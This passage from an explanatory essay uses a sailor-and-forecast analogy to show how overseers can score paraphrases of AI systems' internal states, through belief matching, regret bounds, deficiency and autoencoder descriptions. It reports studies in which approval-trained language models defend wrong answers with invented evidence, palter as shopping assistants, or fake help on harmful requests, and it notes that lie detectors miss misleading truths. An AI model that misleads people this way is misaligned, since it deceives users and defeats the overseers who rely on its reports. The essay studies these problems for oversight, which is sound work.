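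Andreas and colleagues treated two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. There are no existing translations to learn from, because nobody speaks both neuralese and English. Pairing an agent's message with what a person says in the same situation isn't enough, because the agent and the person may mention different things.

Suppose windy and still days are equally common, and an agent sends a message on 90 per cent of windy days and 10 per cent of still ones. A listener who knows these rates and receives the message should be 90 per cent sure of wind. People say "breezy" on 45 per cent of windy days and 5 per cent of still ones, and "another day" on half of each kind of day. "Breezy" also makes a listener 90 per cent sure of wind, so it is a perfect translation. But a method that picks the phrase people use most often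 when the agent sends its message would choose "another day", which gives the listener no information about the wind.

The score for a translation is the average, over the situations a listener may be in, of a quantity called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D:

D = Σ (probability of a state after the original message) × log (that probability ÷ its probability after the translation)

D is zero when both messages produce the same beliefs, and it grows as the beliefs differ more. For the agent's messages, Andreas and colleagues calculated the probabilities from the agent's own behaviour. For English phrases, they used a model fitted to records of people describing the same things or playing the same game. They then chose the phrase with the smallest D from a fixed list.

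An overseer can use D to measure closeness without first putting the source claim into words. If even the best phrase has a large D, no phrase on the list is a good paraphrase. But the method needs a set of situations that makes sense for both the agent and people. In a game, the designers can supply this set. If a system has noticed something about the atmosphere that people have never considered, the set may be incomplete in the same way as the overseer's list of possible states.

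Andreas and colleagues also considered translating by what a listener would do, and explained their choice with an example. One language has a separate word for each of three shapes, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A speaker sees one of the shapes, and a listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to its size. Pairs using the first language always succeed, but pairs using the second can succeed for at most two of the three shapes.

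The speaker now sees a large hexagon. "Many" is the better description, since a hexagon has many sides, but only "few" guarantees that the listener will pull the "large" lever. A translator who cares only about the listener's action therefore has to say "few", which is false and gives the listener completely wrong beliefs about the shape.

The same choice could arise at the harbour on a still day with a dangerous swell, because the harbour has no word for this. "Windy" would keep the sailor safely in harbour, but the sailor might also believe it was windy and tell a friend to fly a kite. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents' messages as well as cooperate with them. Someone could also pick a false word to cause harm.

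### How much reward the translation can cost

Andreas and colleagues proved that matching beliefs also gives some assurance about what people will do. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the listener chooses the action with the best expected reward, a translation with a score of D lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D).

The proof follows the same three steps as the proof of the limit on regret above, but with beliefs in place of states. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of beliefs assign to any one claim. For rewards between 0 and 1, switching from one set of beliefs to the other changes an action's expected reward by at most δ. The proof makes this switch twice, so acting on the translation lowers expected reward by at most 2δ. Pinsker's inequality bounds δ by √(D/2), so the loss is at most √(2D). Jensen's inequality extends this bound from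 one situation to an average over many.

The table shows the limit for beliefs about the wind, along with the value of 2δ from the middle of the proof. "None" means that the limit is at least 1, which adds no information because rewards are already between 0 and 1.

| Chance of wind after the source claim | Chance of wind after the paraphrase | D | Limit from √(2D) | Limit from 2δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
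| 50% | 45% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.51 | None | 0.80 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.69 | None | None |
| 100% | 0% | Infinite | None | None |
| 99% | 100% | Infinite | None | 0.02 |

The limit is 0.1 when D is 0.005, and it rules out no loss once D reaches 0.5. Even a limit of 0.1 may allow a large loss, because it is a fraction of the difference between the worst and best possible outcomes. If that difference is 50,000 dollars, the guarantee allows an average loss of 5,000 dollars.

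D is infinite whenever the paraphrase rules out a state that the source claim allows, and the theorem then offers no protection. This happens if the system is certain of wind and the sailor fully believes the false paraphrase "still". A vague paraphrase leaves open every state the source claim allows, so D stays finite and the theorem still protects people.

It doesn't protect them from much vagueness either. If the source claim states that wind is certain and the paraphrase leaves it out, √(2D) is below 1 only if the sailor would have given wind a probability of more than about 61 per cent anyway. An overseer can rely on the limit when people would usually guess the missing words correctly.

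In the last row of the table, the source claim gives a still day a 1 per cent chance, and the paraphrase rules it out. D is therefore infinite, but the loss from using the paraphrase is at most 0.02. An overseer who can calculate δ should use it, because 2δ is never a looser limit than √(2D). D is still useful for choosing among phrases if the overseer particularly wants to avoid ruling out a real possibility.

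The theorem also assumes that the listener interprets phrases as the modelled speakers use them and then chooses well. Its guarantee doesn't cover a visitor who thinks "breezy" means a pleasant day. The printed proof weights the listener's situations differently when averaging D than when averaging reward, so it is strictly valid only if the two weightings agree. If a phrase misleads people mainly in storms, and storms count for little in the average D, the calculated limit will be too optimistic. Andreas and colleagues present the theorem as a source of intuition about simplified games and use experiments to see what happens in harder ones.

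### What the experiments found

In the colour and bird games, both players saw two colours or two photographs of birds, and the listener had to work out which one the speaker meant. In the driving game, the listener had to work out which of two situations the other driver was in. Random guessing is right half the time in each game. To test translations into English, Andreas and colleagues used a simulated human listener, whose judgements matched those of real people 83 per cent of the time for colours and 77 per cent for birds and driving.

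*Translating Neuralese* compared belief matching with choosing a phrase at random and with a *direct* method, which picks the phrase that people are most likely to use when the agent sends its message. The colour and bird figures come from the same paper. The last column shows how the same listener did with a speaker of its own language.

| Task | Random | Direct | Belief matching | No translation needed |
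|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to simulated human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds, agent to simulated human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving, agent to simulated human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Driving, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Belief matching did best in every comparison. For colours, the simulated human understood the translated agent slightly better than it understood people. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agent had found a better way of describing colours than the people in their data, and that translation preserved the advantage. For driving, though, the simulated human worked out the agent's situation only 57 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

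Andreas and colleagues also used the driving game to test what the agents did with the translations. Pairs of people had played 382 games, with messages of one to three words, and 100 were kept for testing. The researchers replayed one person's moves and messages, translated the messages into neuralese, and let an agent drive the other car. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with the direct method and 1.35 with random translations. Two agents communicating in neuralese earned 1.93.

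Belief matching recovered about a third of the difference between random translations and a shared language, and the direct method recovered about a quarter. Both methods got cars to their goals 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for random translations and 71 per cent for two agents sharing a language. Translation may not explain all of the remaining difference, because two agents can respond to each other, while the person's side was replayed and didn't respond to anything the agent sent.

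These experiments are good evidence that matching beliefs is better than matching habits of speech. They are weaker evidence that a good match leads to good decisions, since the advantage over the direct method was only 0.05 in the one game that measured decisions.

### Dropping the paired examples

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate agents' codes using only the agents' messages and a separate collection of English picture captions. They point out that earlier methods, including the one by Andreas and colleagues, relied on collecting agents' messages and human phrases from the same games. In the 2025 study, one agent saw a picture and sent six symbols, and another had to find that picture among ten. The agents succeeded between 71 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on how similar the pictures were.

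The translations usually named the main objects in a picture but missed finer details. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation's wording matches reference texts, they scored between 6 and 9, while messages from agents that communicated at random scored below 0.1. Levy and colleagues also measured how well each translation fitted the picture. Neither measure shows whether a reader could choose the right picture, as the agents had to. In the hardest game, all ten pictures showed the same kind of thing, such as giraffes, so "a giraffe in a field" could be an excellent caption without helping a reader choose.

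Engineers can also change the code an AI system uses to communicate. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) describes agents trained to do well at their task while keeping their messages informative and simple. Rewarding informative messages made the agents settle on a code faster, and penalising complexity made their communication more like human language. A simpler code might mean that less is lost when messages are paraphrased for an overseer, but it might also limit what the system can express.

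### False words that help only once

The hexagon example doesn't show how often a false word would help, or what harm it would do. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) describes simulated speakers advising a listener who has to choose among three actions. Speakers that tried to give the listener accurate beliefs always told the truth. Those that tried only to improve the listener's next choice told the truth a third of the time, and often exaggerated whatever mattered most to the decision.

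The exaggeration helped with the immediate decision. The listener picked the best action 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent after hearing the truthful speakers, and earned an average of 1.18 instead of 0.54. But when the listener used the same advice across all the possible sets of actions, the average was 0.49 with the exaggerating speakers and still 0.54 with the truthful ones. A false paraphrase that gives the sailor zero regret tomorrow may therefore lead to worse choices than a true one if the sailor remembers it and uses it for other decisions later.

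Real people make this compromise too. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with a game in which the truest message and the most useful one could differ. Participants cared about both the listener's beliefs and the listener's actions, and they compromised when the two conflicted. So when a meteorologist writes a paraphrase for sailors, the overseer can't assume that he chose every word because it is true. She should ask which decision he had in mind and whether anyone else will read the forecast.

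### Finding the cost of missing information

In 1964, the statistician Lucien Le Cam proved exactly how much a lossy message can worsen a decision when nobody knows in advance what the decision will be. *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) explains the result. Someone who hears only the paraphrase can try to imitate someone who hears the source claim, guessing at random wherever the paraphrase leaves something out. The *deficiency* of the paraphrase is the error of the best possible imitation in the state of the world where that error is largest.

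*Complementary Information Sources* (2026) measures this error in the same way as δ, for decisions whose outcomes are worth between 0 and 1. If the deficiency is 0.1, using the paraphrase loses at most 0.1 in any decision, and if the deficiency is larger, the loss is more than 0.1 in at least one decision.

Suppose the source claim is always right about whether it is windy, and the paraphrase never mentions the wind. The best way to imitate the source from the paraphrase is to toss a coin, so the deficiency is 0.5. A listener who bets on the wind and wins 1 for being right loses 0.5 on average by hearing the paraphrase instead of the source. If the paraphrase includes a word about the wind that is right 90 per cent of the time, on both windy and still days, the deficiency falls to 0.1.

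Deficiency measures how much information a paraphrase loses for a listener who knows how it was produced and makes the best use of it. A forecaster who always says "still" when it will be windy and "windy" when it will be still has a deficiency of zero, because anyone who knew this could reverse the word. A sailor who takes the word literally would make the wrong decision every day. The overseer therefore needs a separate check on how people actually read the paraphrase.

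Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, separate these problems for a particular set of decisions. They studied a controller that decides whether a language model should help with a request, ask for more information or refuse. The controller sees only a few features of the model's internal state, which makes its position similar to that of a sailor with a few words about the weather. Li and Shen divide its avoidable loss into three parts:

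- the loss that remains even if the controller makes the best possible use of what it sees
- the extra loss from restricting the controller to certain kinds of rule
- the extra loss from choosing a poor rule of the permitted kind.

Better training can reduce only the last of these. If the first is large, the controller needs to see something else. Likewise, if sailors keep making bad decisions, the people running the harbour should find out whether the sailors misunderstand the forecast or whether it lacks a word they need. If the forecast is only "hot and rainy", explaining those words won't tell the sailors about the wind.

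In one example, two requests came under the same written policy and looked identical to a controller without full information. One was legitimate and included asking for help arranging an accessible meeting, while the other asked for fabricated documents. With full information, the controller could help with the first and refuse the second, for an average loss of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without it, the best single choice was to refuse both, for a loss of about 0.31. Li and Shen chose this pair after seeing the data, to show how the loss arises.

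Across whole sets of requests to SmolLM2, a small language model, the effect was smaller but consistent. Two people rated the responses, and the controller received two on/off features and the written policy. On 96 cases from policy areas that Li and Shen had not used to fit the controller, the missing information caused a loss of 0.117 with one sparse autoencoder and 0.108 with another. On an earlier set of 80 cases, which included areas used for fitting, the loss was about 0.035 with each. These figures apply to the recorded responses and ratings, and new responses could give different figures.

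Checking cases two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose the harbour calls three kinds of day "hot", and the sailor has three plans, each of which fails on a different kind of day and works on the other two. An overseer who compared the kinds of day in pairs would find no problem, because some plan works on both days in any pair. But no plan works on all three, and the best the sailor can do is choose at random and fail a third of the time. Li and Shen built a controlled example of this with a language model, but they could not replicate the one they found by searching ordinary requests. They also proved that the smallest conflicting groups never contain more cases than there are plans, so with three plans the overseer needs to check only pairs and groups of three.

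She should look at the worst case as well as the average. If the sailor loses everything to a swell on one "hot" day in 200, the average regret from that word is only 0.005.

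## Guarding against paraphrases chosen to mislead

Many paraphrases can be equally close to the truth, so whoever picks one can influence the listener's decision without making the paraphrase less accurate. Suppose the harbour has ten pairs of words for the weather, and only the wind affects whether the sailor should go out. The overseer accepts any forecast that uses one word from each pair and gets at most one wrong. On a windy day, she will accept one forecast that is entirely right and ten that contain a single mistake. Those ten are all at distance 1 from the truth, but only the one that wrongly says "still" would lead the sailor to go out.

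A careless forecaster who gets one random word wrong in each ten-word forecast will say "still" on one windy day in ten. A forecaster who earns money only when a sailor hires one of his boats can say "still" on every windy day and get the other nine words right. His forecasts score as well as the careless forecaster's but do harm ten times as often.

A more detailed forecast widens this gap. With a hundred pairs of words, a random mistake affects the wind only one time in a hundred, but the boat owner can still get the wind wrong every time while his forecasts are 99 per cent accurate.

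### The worst paraphrase within a tolerance

The overseer can measure this danger by working out the regret from every paraphrase she would accept and taking the largest:

worst regret at tolerance t = the largest regret from any paraphrase at distance t or less

The sailor still loses 0.6 by going out in the wind, so the careless forecaster causes an average regret of 0.06 on windy days. The worst regret reaches 0.6 as soon as the overseer allows a single mistake.

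Average regret depends on how often each paraphrase occurs. A careless forecaster's past mistakes are a reasonable guide to this, but the boat owner's record is not. If the last 200 days were still, the truth suited him every day, so his perfect record is no evidence of what he will say on a windy day. The worst regret doesn't depend on the writer's habits or motives, so it is the safer figure when the overseer has reason to distrust the writer. It can be too pessimistic, because an interested party chooses the paraphrase that benefits him, which may not be the one that hurts the sailor most. But an overseer rarely knows enough about what an AI system's training has rewarded to rule out the worst case.

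A tolerance still gives protection when the stakes change gradually, because the previous section's limit on regret holds for every paraphrase at a given distance, even one chosen to mislead.

### Misleading without a false word

The boat owner can mislead the sailor without saying anything false, by giving nine true words and leaving out the wind. Under the average score, a missing word counts as half a mistake, so this forecast is closer to the truth than one that gets the wind right but the cloud cover wrong. But if the sailor assumes the day is calm when the forecast doesn't mention wind, the omission does as much harm as saying "still".

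That assumption is reasonable in ordinary conversation. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) explained how speakers convey things they don't say, which he called *implicature*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he started by observing that conversation is usually cooperative, so listeners expect speakers to be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires. A sailor who asks about tomorrow's weather and hears nine details, none of them about the wind, will conclude that the wind isn't worth mentioning.

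True words can also directly suggest something false. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, distinguishes lying, which is knowingly saying something false in order to deceive, from deliberately misleading, which is using a truth to lead people into a false belief. In her example, "I'm an expert on statistics" is the lie, and "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel" is the misleading truth. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* discusses President Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky that "there is no improper relationship", which was true only in the present tense because the relationship had ended months earlier. A boat owner could mislead the sailor in the same way by saying this evening, "There isn't a breath of wind."

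Philosophers disagree about whether misleading people is better than lying to them. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that it is not, other things being equal. Webber (2023) thinks lying is generally worse, and reports Clea Rees's argument that misleading is generally worse, because it exploits the listener's trust in what the speaker suggests as well as in what the speaker says. An overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both can leave the listener with the same false belief. But a score that counts only false statements will miss misleading truths. The overseer therefore needs to compare the source claim with what people believe after hearing the paraphrase, including what they infer from what it leaves out.

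A listener who knows the speaker's motives can sometimes avoid being misled by the speaker's choice of facts. *Selected Facts* analyses a speaker who chooses which true fact to reveal to someone deciding whether to accept a proposal, and gives conditions under which the listener still always makes the right decision. For example, a sailor who knows that a boat owner would have mentioned a calm day can take the owner's silence as a warning, but a visitor who thinks the owner is a neutral forecaster would miss it.

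### Experiments on misleading with true statements

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) tested how well true statements deceive people in negotiations. The researchers use "paltering" to mean actively using true statements to create a false impression.

In the main experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth 36 to 44 million dollars for ordinary housing and more than 60 million for commercial use. The sellers earned real money for a higher price. They knew that the buyer ran a housing company, and the researchers prompted them to ask whether the buyer planned a commercial development. The buyer did plan one. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others paltered, with replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."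 Each seller then wrote down the lowest price they would accept.

| | Truth | Misleading truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Average lowest acceptable price | $53.64m | $46.46m | $45.23m |
| Trust in the buyer before learning the plan, out of 7 | 4.67 | 5.05 | 4.82 |
| Buyer's honesty after learning the plan, out of 7 | 5.99 | 2.98 | 2.32 |

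The misleading truth lowered the price about 85 per cent as much as the lie did, and none of the differences between the two in the table was statistically significant. The sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the plan, so an overseer can't rely on people to notice that a true paraphrase has misled them.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the buyer's words. The sellers already knew that the buyer's company built housing, and no group received an evasive answer that left out this fact. Some sellers might have assumed the buyer planned a housing development regardless of the answer they heard. But a misleading paraphrase is likely to work the same way, by confirming what people already expect.

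People are also more willing to palter than to lie. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could tell the truth or say the car had never had problems. Another could tell the truth or say that the car drove smoothly and had started last week in freezing weather. The lie gave an 80 per cent chance of a one-dollar bonus, the true but misleading answer 60 per cent and the honest answer 30 per cent. Although lying was more likely to earn the bonus, only 55 per cent of the first group lied, while 71 per cent of the second group paltered.

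Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52 per cent said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21 per cent said they lied. One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, later faced questions about the data in other papers. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who collected the data, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect the data for the survey of executives but not for any of the experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

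### Training AI systems on human approval

An AI system can learn to mislead without anyone intending it. Developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a system to produce answers that people approve of, usually with a second model that predicts their approval. If people approve of convincing wrong answers, the training rewards those too.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test with human judges. A small language model answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five people judged its answers, with three minutes for each. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but the share of its wrong answers that the judges accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The trained model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. In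 a similar test with computer programs, the judges' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent.

These figures are no longer good evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training setup had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted approval was never given the stories. They reran one version with a newer language model, full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the test with human judges. They still accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

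The faulty setup does resemble an overseer's position in one respect, because a judge who cannot see the relevant facts can only reward what sounds right. But this may not be enough to produce the effect. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts while keeping the newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as approval rose.

A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), directly measured paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. It tested two small language models, released in 2023 and 2024, as shopping assistants. The assistant saw details of three products, while the customer saw only the prices. After the models were trained for customer satisfaction, more than 80 per cent of their answers received the top rating, but paltering increased by 57.8 per cent. False claims increased as well. When a cheap product lacked the feature the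 customer wanted, one model said or implied that the product had it 67.9 per cent of the time, up from 11.8 per cent before the training. The researchers' estimates of what the models believed suggested that the models had become less likely to report what they knew, rather than confused about the products.

Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of customers' decisions, holding the other kinds fixed. The loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after it, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed just above 0.5. In the trained assistants, paltering was therefore the most harmful of the four kinds they measured. These estimates rely on another AI model to recognise paltering, which agreed with the majority of human raters 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but the raters often disagreed with one another. On two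 other sets of questions, training increased paltering by only 7.9 and 4.1 per cent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

Other evidence is less worrying. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied a different kind of dishonesty, in which a model pretends to help with a harmful request but gives a useless answer. Across six public versions of models, those trained on preferences did not do this significantly more often than those trained only on examples. Six versions are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the result is only weak evidence about true statements that mislead.

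Researchers have begun to treat misleading truths as a separate problem. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies them as "pragmatic distortion", a category alongside fabrication and omission. *DECOR* (2026) describes a way to check AI-written text for accounts that are technically true but incomplete, and for wording that hides what something is. But *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tries to detect lies from a model's internal state, looks only for statements the model believes to be false and excludes misleading truths by design. An overseer who relied on such a detector would miss a forecast that misled only by leaving out the wind.

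### Fixing the question and weighting the facts

An overseer can greatly limit the paraphraser by fixing the question before seeing the paraphrase, but this is not enough if the paraphraser can answer a different question. In the land experiment, the sellers asked about the buyer's plans and heard about the company's past. The overseer should therefore also fix the possible answers, for example "windy", "still" or "don't know" for each hour of the trip. A paraphraser who wants to mislead the sailor then has to say something false or pretend not to know. False statements are easier to check against the weather afterwards, and lie detectors are designed to detect them.

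She can also weight each fact by how much regret a mistake about it could cause. If the wind has a weight of 0.6 and the other nine words have a weight of zero, a tolerance of 0.1 rules out every forecast that gets the wind wrong. A missing word needs the same weight as a wrong one if the sailor is likely to guess it wrong.

Weighting the facts one at a time can miss mistakes that are dangerous only together. Suppose strong wind and a heavy swell are both coming, and the sailor will stay in harbour after hearing of either. A mistake about one of them does no harm, but a forecast that gets both wrong sends the sailor out. The overseer should calculate the regret for every combination of mistakes that she would allow. With ten facts and up to two mistakes, there are only 55 combinations to check.

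To weight the parts of a claim by their stakes, people need to know which parts matter. They can know this without knowing whether the claim is true, so they may still need a paraphrase. The sailor knows that wind is dangerous without knowing whether it will blow tomorrow. But he can't weight dangers he has never heard of. If the system's forecast depends on an atmospheric pattern that has no human name, nobody can give that pattern a sensible weight.

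People can still limit how much they stand to lose from a misleading paraphrase. A sailor who stays in sheltered water close to the quay for an hour has less to lose from any wrong forecast. This lowers the worst-case regret even if nobody knows which fact the forecast got wrong, but the sailor gives up most of a good day's sailing.

### Comparing paraphrases from different sources

A decision-maker who lacks knowledge can also listen to advisers who want different things. The economists Milgrom and Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition between advisers can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge if their interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, an innkeeper who earns money when the sailor stays ashore has a reason to mention a dangerous swell that the boat owner left out, even if the sailor wouldn't have thought to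 ask about it.

This works only if someone wants the sailor to know the truth and can support it with evidence the sailor can check. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition, each possible state must have at least one adviser who wants it known. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition generally isn't enough to protect a decision-maker who is poorly informed or doesn't think about the advisers' motives, unless the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

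The overseer can therefore learn a lot by comparing paraphrases from independent sources, but much less if the sources share a bias. Two careless forecasters who each get one word in ten wrong, independently and at random, will both get the wind wrong only one time in a hundred. If they disagree, the overseer knows what to check. Two boat owners with the same bias will both say "still" on every windy day, and their agreement will look reassuring. Two copies of an AI system, or two systems trained to win the approval of the same people, may be more like the boat owners than the forecasters.

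### Asking for detail at random points

An overseer who can't check everything can check a few points at random. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who has time to check only one fact and a speaker who always wants the answer "yes". In one of their examples, adapted here to the harbour, a trip is safe if at least two of the wind, the swell and the visibility are good. All eight combinations of good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the boat owner always claims that the trip is safe.

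The sailor asks the owner to name two things that are good, tosses a coin to pick one, checks it, and goes out only if it is good. The sailor can make a wrong decision only when exactly one of the three things is good, which happens on three-eighths of days. On those days the owner names the good one and a bad one, and half the time the sailor checks the good one and wrongly goes out. The overall chance of a wrong decision is therefore 3/16, or about 19 per cent. Without the coin toss, the best possible rule goes wrong 25 per cent of the time.

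Random checking isn't always best. In another of their examples, the speaker has to show that two quantities, each between 0 and 1, add up to at least 1. Checking one at random against the speaker's report leads to a wrong decision a quarter of the time. Asking the speaker to show that one of the quantities is at least two-thirds reduces this to a sixth.

It also matters who chooses what to check. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) models a seller who knows which features of a product are good and a buyer who can inspect one before deciding. If only one of three features is good, a buyer who inspects one at random finds it a third of the time, while a buyer whom the seller directs to the best feature always finds it. In this model, a buyer who understands the seller's motive still does at least as well as by checking at random, because he treats a good result as weaker evidence. A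 buyer who treated the seller's suggestion as a random pick would overrate the product.

The overseer should therefore choose the points herself, after she has the paraphrase, and draw them from her own list of ten facts rather than from the facts the paraphrase mentions. Otherwise, if the boat owner left out the wind, she will never ask about it. She also needs some way to check the answers, because AI systems can invent convincing detail.

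One random check finds a single planted mistake only one time in ten, so if the overseer knows that the wind is the fact that matters, she should check it every time. Random checks are more useful when she doesn't know which fact matters and the same system makes many forecasts. If the system plants one mistake in each of 20 forecasts and she checks one random fact in each, she has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake.

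## Testing paraphrases that AI systems produce

An overseer can't check a paraphrase of a pattern of numbers inside a neural network the way she can check a weather forecast against the weather. Translators use a test that helps with this, translating a sentence back to see whether they recover the original. In *Lost in Machine Translation*, Cohn-Gordon and Goodman (2019) found that two translation systems turned both "I cut my finger" and "I cut my finger off" into the same French sentence. A French reader couldn't tell which was meant, and translating back could recover at most one of the originals.

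Researchers modified a translation system to prefer sentences from which the original could be recovered. When English sentences were translated into German and back, the change raised their match with the original wording from 43 to 47 on the 100-point BLEU scale. The researchers used a different system to translate the German back into English, because a system tested on its own back-translations can improve its score without producing meaningful German.

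### Rebuilding an internal state from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, apply a similar test to language models. While a model reads a text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers called an *activation*. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, puts the activation into English and back again:

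1. One copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, receives the activation and writes a short description.
2. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and produces an activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the rebuilt activation and the original.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that this test is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the description directly.

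The rebuilding score compares the error with that of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always gives the average activation:

rebuilding score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always giving the average)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20 to 40 per cent of the variation was lost in the conversion to English and back. The score measures how much a paraphrase loses without anyone having to state the source claim, but it doesn't show what was lost or whether that matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that some information in a model may be impossible to put into words.

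The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman avoided this danger by using a separate system. To keep the descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. Some early runs without the summaries ended in garbled text even though the reconstruction score rose.

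They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French to look for a private code. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. Removing contradictory claims lowered the score much more, which suggests that these claims help the reconstructor even though they cannot all be true.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. One description, of a model completing a couplet about a carrot, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Another named a particular chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but did not mention that chronicle.

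Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to split descriptions into claims and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring points in the text were also more likely to be true. They therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. This advice is sensible, but the descriptions all come from the same verbaliser and may share its errors.

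The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became. On average, deleting a true claim did the most damage, followed by a false but related claim, then an unrelated one. The pattern was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. The rate of invented claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though false claims helped less than true ones. A false claim that is close to the truth can still move the rebuilt activation in the right direction, so there is little pressure in training to remove it.

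### Useful descriptions that are mostly unsupported

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested usefulness and invention separately. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges and showed each judge only what it needed:

- The *usefulness* judge saw the description and a question with a list of possible answers, but not the original text.
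- The *support* judge saw the text and the description, split the description into claims, and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- The *writing* judge saw only the description and counted unclear, conflicting or repetitive passages.

The judge answered three kinds of usefulness question. In the classification tasks, it had to identify properties of the text, such as its topic, its tense or whether a certain name appeared. It also had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates and predict whether the model would answer a user, refuse or ask for clarification.

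The table gives the results, in per cent, for the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for public models. The prediction column gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Model | Classification | True continuation | Predicted response | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
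| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 |

The judge classified 79 to 86 per cent of texts correctly from their descriptions, although 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in those descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. The writing judge found about two faults in each description. Since a language model acted as all three judges, the figures don't show how well a human overseer would do with the same descriptions.

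A description can be useful even when it is mostly invented. For example, one text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the man's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but supplied three different names, all wrong. It would help a reader understand what the text was about but mislead them about the man's name.

Suppose an AI system represents only that tomorrow will be windy, but a sailor reads the paraphrase "a 43-knot northerly, like the one that sank two boats in March". The sailor rightly stays ashore, although the speed, the direction and the boats are all invented. A paraphrase can therefore lead someone to the right answer even when most of its claims are unsupported. An overseer can rely on it for the questions that someone has tested, but not for the details that make it sound well informed.

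### Comparing a description with a near match

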